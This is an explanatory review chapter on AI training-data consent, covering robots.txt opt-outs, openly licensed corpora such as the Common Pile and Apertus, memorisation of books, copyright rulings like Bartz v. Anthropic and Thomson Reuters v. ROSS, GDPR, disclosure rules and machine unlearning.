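Removing sites that disallowed crawlers in robots.txt cut the share of documents with a 50-word match to *New York Times* pages only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent, because a robots.txt file doesn't protect copies on other sites. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished, including at least one complete article on a site that allowed crawlers.

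Suppose an article appears on $k$ sites, and each refuses crawlers with probability $r$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy stays in the data is

$$1-r^k.$$

Opt-outs work best for text that appears on only one site. If half of all sites opt out, each independently of the others, an article on one site has a 50 percent chance of staying in the training data, while an article on five sites has a 97 percent chance.

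The order of the cleaning steps also matters. If a developer removes duplicates first and happens to keep the newspaper's copy, applying the opt-out then removes the article completely. Applying the opt-out first leaves a blog's copy in the dataset.

Searching for the text itself would catch more copies than filtering by website, but a match doesn't show who owns the words. For example, Medical Xpress, a news site that refuses crawlers, republishes university press releases. One match with Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was a passage from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Fan and colleagues conclude that filtering by website is still the most practical method.

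### Using only openly licensed text

A dataset that respects opt-outs still includes all the text whose owners said nothing about its use. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) followed a stricter rule in *The Common Pile v0.1*, using only text that was in the public domain or had a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. Their 30 sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia, computer code and transcripts of openly licensed YouTube videos.

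The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat models of the same size trained on the same amount of data, such as Meta's Llama 1, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at code and academic knowledge. It did worse on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of physical objects.

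The comparison with Llama 1 favours the Common Pile, because Llama 1 dates from 2023 and methods for selecting data have improved since. In a fairer comparison, Kandpal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models in the same way on several datasets. The model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web dataset, did best on most tests, but the Common Pile model did best on academic and science exams.

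The contents of the Common Pile probably explain this pattern. It has plenty of scholarly and legal writing but few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport, which other researchers have found to matter for performance on HellaSwag. Training only on permitted data does seem to change behaviour here, producing a model that is better at exams than at everyday situations.

The supply of permitted text is also limited. To train Comma on 2 trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B did better on most tests, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison isn't fair.

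Openly licensed text is even scarcer in other languages. For *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) collected 154.56 billion tokens of it in German. Historical newspapers make up 47 percent and a collection of public-domain literature another 32 percent, while science and economics together make up less than 1 percent. A model trained only on this text would probably learn a good deal of old-fashioned German and the opinions common when it was written.

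### Is an open licence consent?

An open licence isn't specific consent to AI training. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that the people who granted these licences may not have considered this use. Creative Commons licences cover media "now known or hereafter devised", but someone who licensed a travel guide in 2006 was presumably thinking of readers and other websites. Public-domain books need no licence, and most of their authors are no longer alive to give consent.

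An open licence can also conflict with an opt-out. The Common Pile includes Stack Exchange because its users' answers are openly licensed, but Fan and colleagues removed it because the site refuses AI crawlers. A developer who wants to respect both the licence and the opt-out would have to leave it out.

Openly licensed datasets also suffer from false licence labels, a problem Kandpal and colleagues call *license laundering*. They excluded two collections, YouTube-Commons and OpenAlex, because they couldn't rely on the licence information. The German Commons includes material from both, and YouTube-Commons supplies 9 percent of its tokens. Gienapp and colleagues say they accept some risk of mistakes because open German text is scarce.

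### Apertus

The largest of these experiments is Apertus, a Swiss family of language models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first versions had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the sites that supplied the most text and applied any refusals to crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages. The team kept pages from sites that had no robots.txt file.

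The table compares the base models with other models from the same period. OLMo 2 is an earlier version of the Allen Institute's open models. The columns show, in order, the average score on six tests of language understanding, the score on the 57-subject MMLU exam, and the score on a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages.

| Model | Language understanding | MMLU | Regional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
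| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 61.6% | 54.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0% | 60.5% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 63.4% | 48.8% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 65.2% | 57.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7% | 71.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8% | 83.3% | 69.7% |

The small Apertus model performs well, and its wide range of languages probably helps with regional knowledge. The large model's MMLU score is disappointing. It is only 3.6 points higher than the small model's, while Llama gained 12.5 points from a similar increase in size.

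Opt-outs probably don't explain most of this, since the small model had the same data rules and nearly matched Llama. A large model might benefit more from the missing pages, but the team also ran out of time to find the best training speed for the large model, and suspects that it hadn't finished learning from one of the later data mixtures.

The assistant version of Apertus 70B was also weak at mathematics, scoring 30.8 percent on a set of competition problems, compared with 60.3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the other models had received extra reinforcement learning, which tends to improve mathematics and coding. This difference in training is unrelated to whether developers had permission to use web pages.

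### Where permitted-data models stand in late 2026

Models trained only on permitted data are now useful but still behind the strongest competition. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but that weaknesses on key tasks limited its competitiveness. The Swiss AI Initiative, which develops Apertus, describes it as competitive with the top open models of its size. Version 1.5 has added image input, reasoning and support for longer texts.

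Smaller projects show a similar pattern. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce copying, introduces a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile. The model did better than other open models of its size, but worse than the 7-billion-parameter Comma models and models trained on legally riskier text.

Some developers are also asking for data directly. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch project that combines openly licensed text with material licensed specifically to it. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, can volunteer feedback to help improve Apertus. Asking directly is closer to real consent than treating a missing robots.txt file as permission, though it will supply far less text than the web.

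It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from using only permitted data. The matched comparisons by Fan's and Kandpal's teams used models with fewer than two billion parameters. Larger models trained on permitted data also differ from their competitors in languages, training methods and budget.

### When reliable sites refuse and unreliable ones don't

Average scores can hide a change in which sources a model learns from. *Is Misinformation More Open?* compares the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. It is the source of the blocking rates mentioned earlier, 60.0 percent for reputable sites and 9.1 percent for misinformation sites. The rate for reputable sites was only 23 percent in September 2023.

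Suppose a dataset contains 90 reputable articles and 10 from misinformation sites, and a developer drops every site that bars any AI crawler. On average, 36 reputable articles and about 9 misinformation articles remain. The misinformation share doubles from 10 to 20 percent, even though the developer has added nothing. In general, the ratio of misinformation to reputable text grows by a factor of

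$$\frac{1-0.091}{1-0.600}\approx 2.3.$$

A model that learns from how often claims appear in its data could then become more likely to repeat false ones. Quality filters may not prevent this, since the GPT-3-style filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt scored unreliable news sites as highly as reliable ones. The effect would probably be strongest in models whose developers obey robots.txt and can't afford licences from newspapers.

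This is only a calculation, and it assumes that both kinds of site supply similar amounts of text and that nobody republishes the reputable articles. Some sites also block crawlers without mentioning them in robots.txt. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group appeared to block them.

Nobody has measured the effect on a model. Fan and colleagues' results are mixed. Removing news publishers hardly changed the scores, but respecting opt-outs made the model easier to fool. A direct test would be to train models with and without the sites that opt out, then ask both about false stories that circulated on misinformation sites.

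### Memorising whole books

Memorisation, the ability to reproduce training text, is the behaviour most closely tied to consent, because the exact wording of a novel comes from one author. A model can learn a fact such as the capital of Australia from thousands of pages, so learning it doesn't depend on any particular author's permission.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured it for 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used. The team divided each book into overlapping passages and calculated the probability that a model would continue each passage exactly as the book does for 50 tokens. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token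 at position $i$, that is

$$P=q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_{50}.$$

Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90 percent, $P$ is only about 0.5 percent. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if $P$ was at least 0.1 percent, which requires about 87 percent per token. A model very rarely reaches that level on text it hasn't memorised.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. The researchers got it to reproduce nearly all of the *Harry Potter* book.

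An average memorisation rate can hide the fact that a model has memorised a whole book. If a model memorised all of one book and no part of 199 others of the same length, its average rate would be 0.5 percent. That sounds negligible, but it would still matter to that book's author. The results also undermine a claim AI companies often make in copyright lawsuits, that models contain only statistical patterns and no copies.

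Researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises one text and not another. Model size is one factor. When Fan and colleagues gave models the openings of *New York Times* articles, the longest stretch of output that matched the original was on average 59 percent longer for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters than for one with half a billion. Repetition is another factor, and it may help explain why models memorise *Harry Potter*, since famous books are often copied and quoted online.

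### How to reduce memorisation

Removing the text is the simplest remedy, but copies make it less effective. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the compliant model's matches with *New York Times* articles were 8 percent shorter on average than the other model's. It also answered fewer factual questions about the articles correctly (27.5 percent, compared with 28.9 percent), but with 1,000 questions that difference could be due to chance.

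Developers can also change the training method. Apertus uses a version of *Goldfish loss*, which leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation. The model still reads these tokens, but training doesn't teach it to predict them at those positions. A rule based on the previous 50 tokens determines which tokens to skip, so training skips the same ones in every exact copy of a passage.

Apertus skips about 2 percent of tokens, or ten in a 500-token passage. If the model has a 50 percent chance of guessing each one from context, its chance of getting all ten right is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1 percent. One wrong word may also make the rest of the passage diverge from the original.

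Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested how closely Apertus reproduces its training text by planting passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, up to 128 times each. They scored the model's continuation of each passage from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the original. With ordinary sampling, Apertus 70B scored 0.180 on passages planted 128 times and 0.175 on passages that weren't planted, so repetition made almost no difference.

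The method fails when copies differ slightly. An extra line break changes the previous 50 tokens, so the rule skips different words, and the model can learn from one copy what was missing from another. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more. All 22 came from works found across the web, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. A modern bestseller with many slightly different pirate copies might have the same problem.

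Using only permitted text doesn't prevent memorisation. A developer with little permitted text has to train on it repeatedly, as Kandpal and colleagues did, which makes the model more likely to copy it. Copying a Shakespeare play is harmless, but someone who described their illness on an openly licensed forum may object to a model reproducing what they wrote.

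## What does the law require, and can a trained model be made to forget?

Few laws on training data concern its quality. The EU's AI Act does require data for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. But most court cases so far have been about how a developer got the data and whether its product takes customers from the people who created that data.

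### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law allows some copying without permission, under a doctrine called fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it was taken, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favours transformative uses, which do something new with the work instead of replacing it.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied these factors to Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books by mid-2022. In 2024 it began buying millions of printed books, which its contractors cut apart, scanned and threw away. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was "exceedingly transformative", and compared it to a person reading widely and then writing something new. He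 also ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each scan only replaced a paper copy, but that keeping the pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic had stored them permanently, including books it had decided never to train on, so Alsup treated the library as a separate use that training couldn't justify.

A pirated file and a scanned paperback of the same novel would teach a model the same things, but Anthropic was entitled to keep only the scan. Anthropic wanted the books for their quality (Alsup found that it valued good writing "an editor would approve of"), but that didn't make the pirated copies lawful.

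The ruling on training does not settle whether a model may show users passages from the books it was trained on. The authors never alleged that Claude had done so, and Anthropic ran software to block such output. Alsup wrote that the authors would have "a different case" if Claude had shown users such passages.

Two days later Vince Chhabria, a judge on the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, and it also won on training, but Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be unlawful. He was concerned about market dilution. A model trained on thousands of romance novels could produce so many new ones that people buy fewer by human writers, even if it never copies a sentence. Meta won because the authors who sued offered almost no evidence that this was happening to their books. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument by comparing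 it to a complaint that schools teach children to write. He found that training didn't displace demand for the originals, according to *District Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Works to Train Large Language Models* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025).

Chhabria seems right that a model that can write a novel in minutes affects the market differently from a classroom of children. But market dilution will be hard for any one author to prove, because the harm, if there is any, comes from all the books together. Leaving out one novelist's books would barely change a model's ability to write novels, just as removing news publishers hardly changed the test scores described earlier.

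### An appeals court rules on Ross

In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. ROSS had first asked for a licence to train on Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts.

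ROSS then paid a contractor for about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, which the memo writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save time, the writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of legal points that its editors write. The lower court had found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 headnotes.

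ROSS's customers saw only passages from court decisions, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), this didn't help ROSS because it had used the headnotes to build a product that helped lawyers find the law, which is what Westlaw used them for. The court therefore called the use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court decisions. Copying was faster, but the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying." It also didn't matter that ROSS had used well under 1 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes.

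Montgomery-Reeves stressed that ROSS's system was not generative AI and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Both sides of the wider argument still see the case as relevant. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) comes from a group that represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

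The reasoning probably puts some chatbots at more legal risk than others. A chatbot trained on news articles looks a good deal like ROSS if it answers questions for people who would otherwise have read the newspaper, but not if it helps people write code.

### What American courts haven't settled

Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of 5 November 2026, the courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work. The Third Circuit's ruling doesn't bind judges in California, where many AI companies are based. Copyright owners keep suing, with eight new AI cases in November, according to Harfield (2026) in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

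Judges disagree about market dilution and about piracy. Alsup doubted that a developer could ever justify downloading a pirated book that it could have bought, even if it used the file for training and deleted it at once. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads mainly by their final purpose, which was training.

A third dispute is whether lost licence fees count as harm. Stephanos Bibas, who decided the ROSS case before the appeal, counted harm to a possible market for AI training data, but Alsup and Chhabria refused to. Counting it can be circular, because authors lose a fee only if developers need a licence, which is what the judge has to decide. Still, some publishers now sell such licences, so a market does exist.

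### What $1.5 billion paid for

Anthropic had won the claim over training but still faced a trial over the pirated library. American law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* multiplies the higher figure by the 482,460 books involved and gets $72 billion, which explains why Anthropic settled.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) created a $1.5 billion fund, or about $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees. A judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, rejecting arguments that the sum was too small (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). By then, authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books (AP, 2026).

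The settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines. An author whose book was never registered gets nothing for it, although a model could have learned just as much from it. The settlement resolves only claims about Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025. It gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over anything a model writes.

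Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, subject to any court orders to preserve them. Lieff Cabraser, whose lawyers represented the authors, reports in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that Anthropic certified it hadn't used material from either library in any commercial model. But AP describes the payment as compensation for training Claude on pirated books. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some models on parts of both libraries, so the certification can be true only if customers never used those models.

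In either case, payment, like permission, doesn't change how an existing model behaves, because the text and the training stay the same. Destroying the file doesn't reverse the adjustments made in training either, so a model that could recite a page of a novel before the settlement could still recite it afterward. Payment can affect later models, though, if a developer who has to pay for books buys some and leaves out others.

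### Opt-outs in Europe

The EU has no general fair-use rule, but its 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for text and data mining, the analysis of large amounts of material with software. Anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner hasn't reserved the right. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations don't have to follow these reservations. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting them.

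Judges have had to decide what counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures in 2021 from a stock-photo site whose terms forbade automated copying. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, partly because the site had written its objection in ordinary English, which software couldn't reliably interpret in 2021. A court might well decide differently about a crawler today, since language models can now read terms of service.

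It is also unclear how far the exception covers generative AI. In 2025 a Hungarian court referred *Like Company v. Google* to the EU's Court of Justice. A publisher had sued Google after its chatbot summarised one of the publisher's articles. The Hungarian court asked whether training counts as copying, whether the text-mining exception would cover it, and whether Google is responsible when its chatbot displays part of an article. The Court of Justice's answers bind judges throughout the EU, so the case matters more than a national ruling.

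### Does a model contain copies?

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave nearly opposite answers to this question. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs when given simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, even though they were stored as numbers spread across many parameters. It also held that the text-mining exception didn't apply, because memorising a song goes beyond analysing it.

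In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it couldn't show that anyone had trained the model in the UK. It still argued that the model itself was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this argument because the model didn't store Getty's pictures, though she later allowed Getty to appeal that ruling. Getty won only a narrow point about its watermark appearing in some outputs.

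The evidence explains part of the difference. Models are likely to memorise song lyrics because they are short and appear on many websites, while a model trained on billions of pictures will memorise few of those pictures. The study of *Harry Potter* showed that a model can contain a copy of one work but not another.

The answer also matters more in some countries than in others. In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word, but still ruled that training was fair use.

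### Personal data

In the earlier example of the village clinic, copyright law protects the photographer and the newspaper, but not the nurse in the picture or the reader who wrote about her illness. In the EU, the nurse and the reader would rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to information about identifiable people even if it is public.

A company needs a legal basis to use such information. Consent is one, but a developer can hardly ask everyone mentioned on the web. Most therefore rely on *legitimate interest*, which requires no agreement. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out how to apply it to AI. The company must have a real and lawful interest, such as building a chatbot. It must also need the personal data, so it can't rely on this basis if it could build the same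 model with less. And the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

That last step depends on what people could reasonably expect, the possible harm to them, and any safeguards, such as removing names or offering an easy way to object. It is a rough legal counterpart to Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information comes with the norms of its setting. Health information needs a further justification, so legitimate interest alone wouldn't cover the reader's comment about her illness.

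The approach favours large companies with existing users. In May 2025 a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused and accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis, partly because users could object or make their posts private. The court ruled urgently after a brief examination. Its reasoning would be harder to apply to someone whose name appears on a website they have never visited.

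The same opinion says regulators shouldn't assume that a finished model is anonymous just because it consists of numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of anyone extracting personal data from it or getting such data by asking it questions. If a developer used personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to retrain the model or even delete it. But if the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, even if the training was unlawful. Preventing memorisation therefore helps protect the developer legally, as well as protecting the privacy of the people in the data.

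### What developers must disclose

People can't enforce these rights if they don't know a company used their data. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a form the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

On the form, the developer names large public datasets but describes licensed collections and users' data only in general terms. For text collected from websites, the developer lists the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content, or fewer if it is a small company. The developer gives the size of the text data as one of three bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models in it could differ ten-thousandfold in how much text they learned from.

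The list of domains would probably include a newspaper's site but not a small personal blog. Neither the newspaper nor the blogger could tell from the summary which articles the developer kept after filtering, how often it repeated them, or whether a copy came from another site. The summary is therefore more useful for deciding whom to ask than for proving what a model learned.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to summarize the datasets behind generative AI systems offered to the public. Developers must state, among other things, where the data came from, whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the company bought or licensed them. Unlike the European form, the law does not require a list of domains. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. Early statements from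 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed data and conversations with users, which reveal little to competitors or to an author trying to find out whether her book was used.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, has gone further than most courts by requiring companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled customers about using their pictures to develop face recognition, required the company to delete the models as well as the photographs. In 2022 the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any algorithms built with data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Neither complaint depended on the data being inaccurate.

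Deleting a model stops a company from profiting from data it shouldn't have had, but it can be disproportionate. These were specialised systems, whereas a large language model may serve millions of people and have been trained on only a tiny amount of unlawful data. Deletion also doesn't affect copies that others have downloaded, or other models that have learned from the deleted model's output.

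The exact alternative is to remove the disputed data and train again, which can take weeks for a large model. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described a way to save work, called SISA. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete one document from 20 parts, the developer retrains one model, a twentieth of the work. But deletion requests add up. If 50 requests arrive together and fall at random, the expected number of models to retrain is

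$$20\left(1-\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{50}\right)\approx 18.5,$$

which is nearly all of them. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which would badly weaken a language model.

### How to make a model forget Harry Potter

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of some data without retraining from scratch. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make Llama 2 forget the *Harry Potter* books:

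1. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more inclined to continue any text as *Harry Potter*.
2. They compared the two models. Words that the extra training had made more likely were probably specific to the books.
3. They replaced distinctive names in the books with ordinary ones, and used both models to work out what someone who had never read the books might write next.
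4. They fine-tuned the original model on the text of the books, with these ordinary continuations as the right answers.

The comparison uses the score that a model gives every possible next word before turning the scores into probabilities. If $v$ is the original model's score and $v^{+}$ the score after extra training, the target is

$$v_{\text{target}} = v-\alpha\,\max(0,\;v^{+}-v),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly to push the word down. Suppose the text is "Harry went to school at", only two continuations are possible, and $\alpha$ is 2:

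| Next word | Original score | After extra training | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Eton | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each word's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score, so the probability of "Hogwarts" falls from 88 to 12 percent. The fine-tuning took about one hour on a single processor. Afterwards the model usually continued *Harry Potter* prompts as if it didn't know the story, and did almost as well as before on general tests.

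### How the knowledge comes back

Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested the model in 2024 and found that it still answered questions about *Harry Potter* roughly as well as the original model. The method had changed how the model continued a story more than it had changed the model's knowledge. The model had also lost some knowledge of related subjects.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a stricter test the same year. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, so relearning some shouldn't help with the rest if unlearning had removed them all. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, so most of the information must still have been in the parameters.

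Knowledge can even return by accident. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits to save memory. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that unlearned models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83 percent after quantisation to four bits. Unlearning methods change parameters only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of what the model has learned. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54, for example, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.5 in both cases and erases the change.

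Unlearning can still reduce the chance that an ordinary user sees a private address, especially if the company keeps the parameters to itself and also blocks such output. But a regulator who orders a company to remove someone's data shouldn't accept a model's failure to answer as proof that the data is gone. Testing the model again after retraining it on related material would give better evidence. Leaving the data out before training is more reliable still, but the company has to know in advance what to leave out.

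Sometimes a model's false claim about a person has no source in the training data to remove. In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, though it correctly gave his home town and the number of his children. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but the model could have invented the accusation without seeing it in training. Even if OpenAI deleted every page that mentioned Holmen, a model might still make up another story about him.
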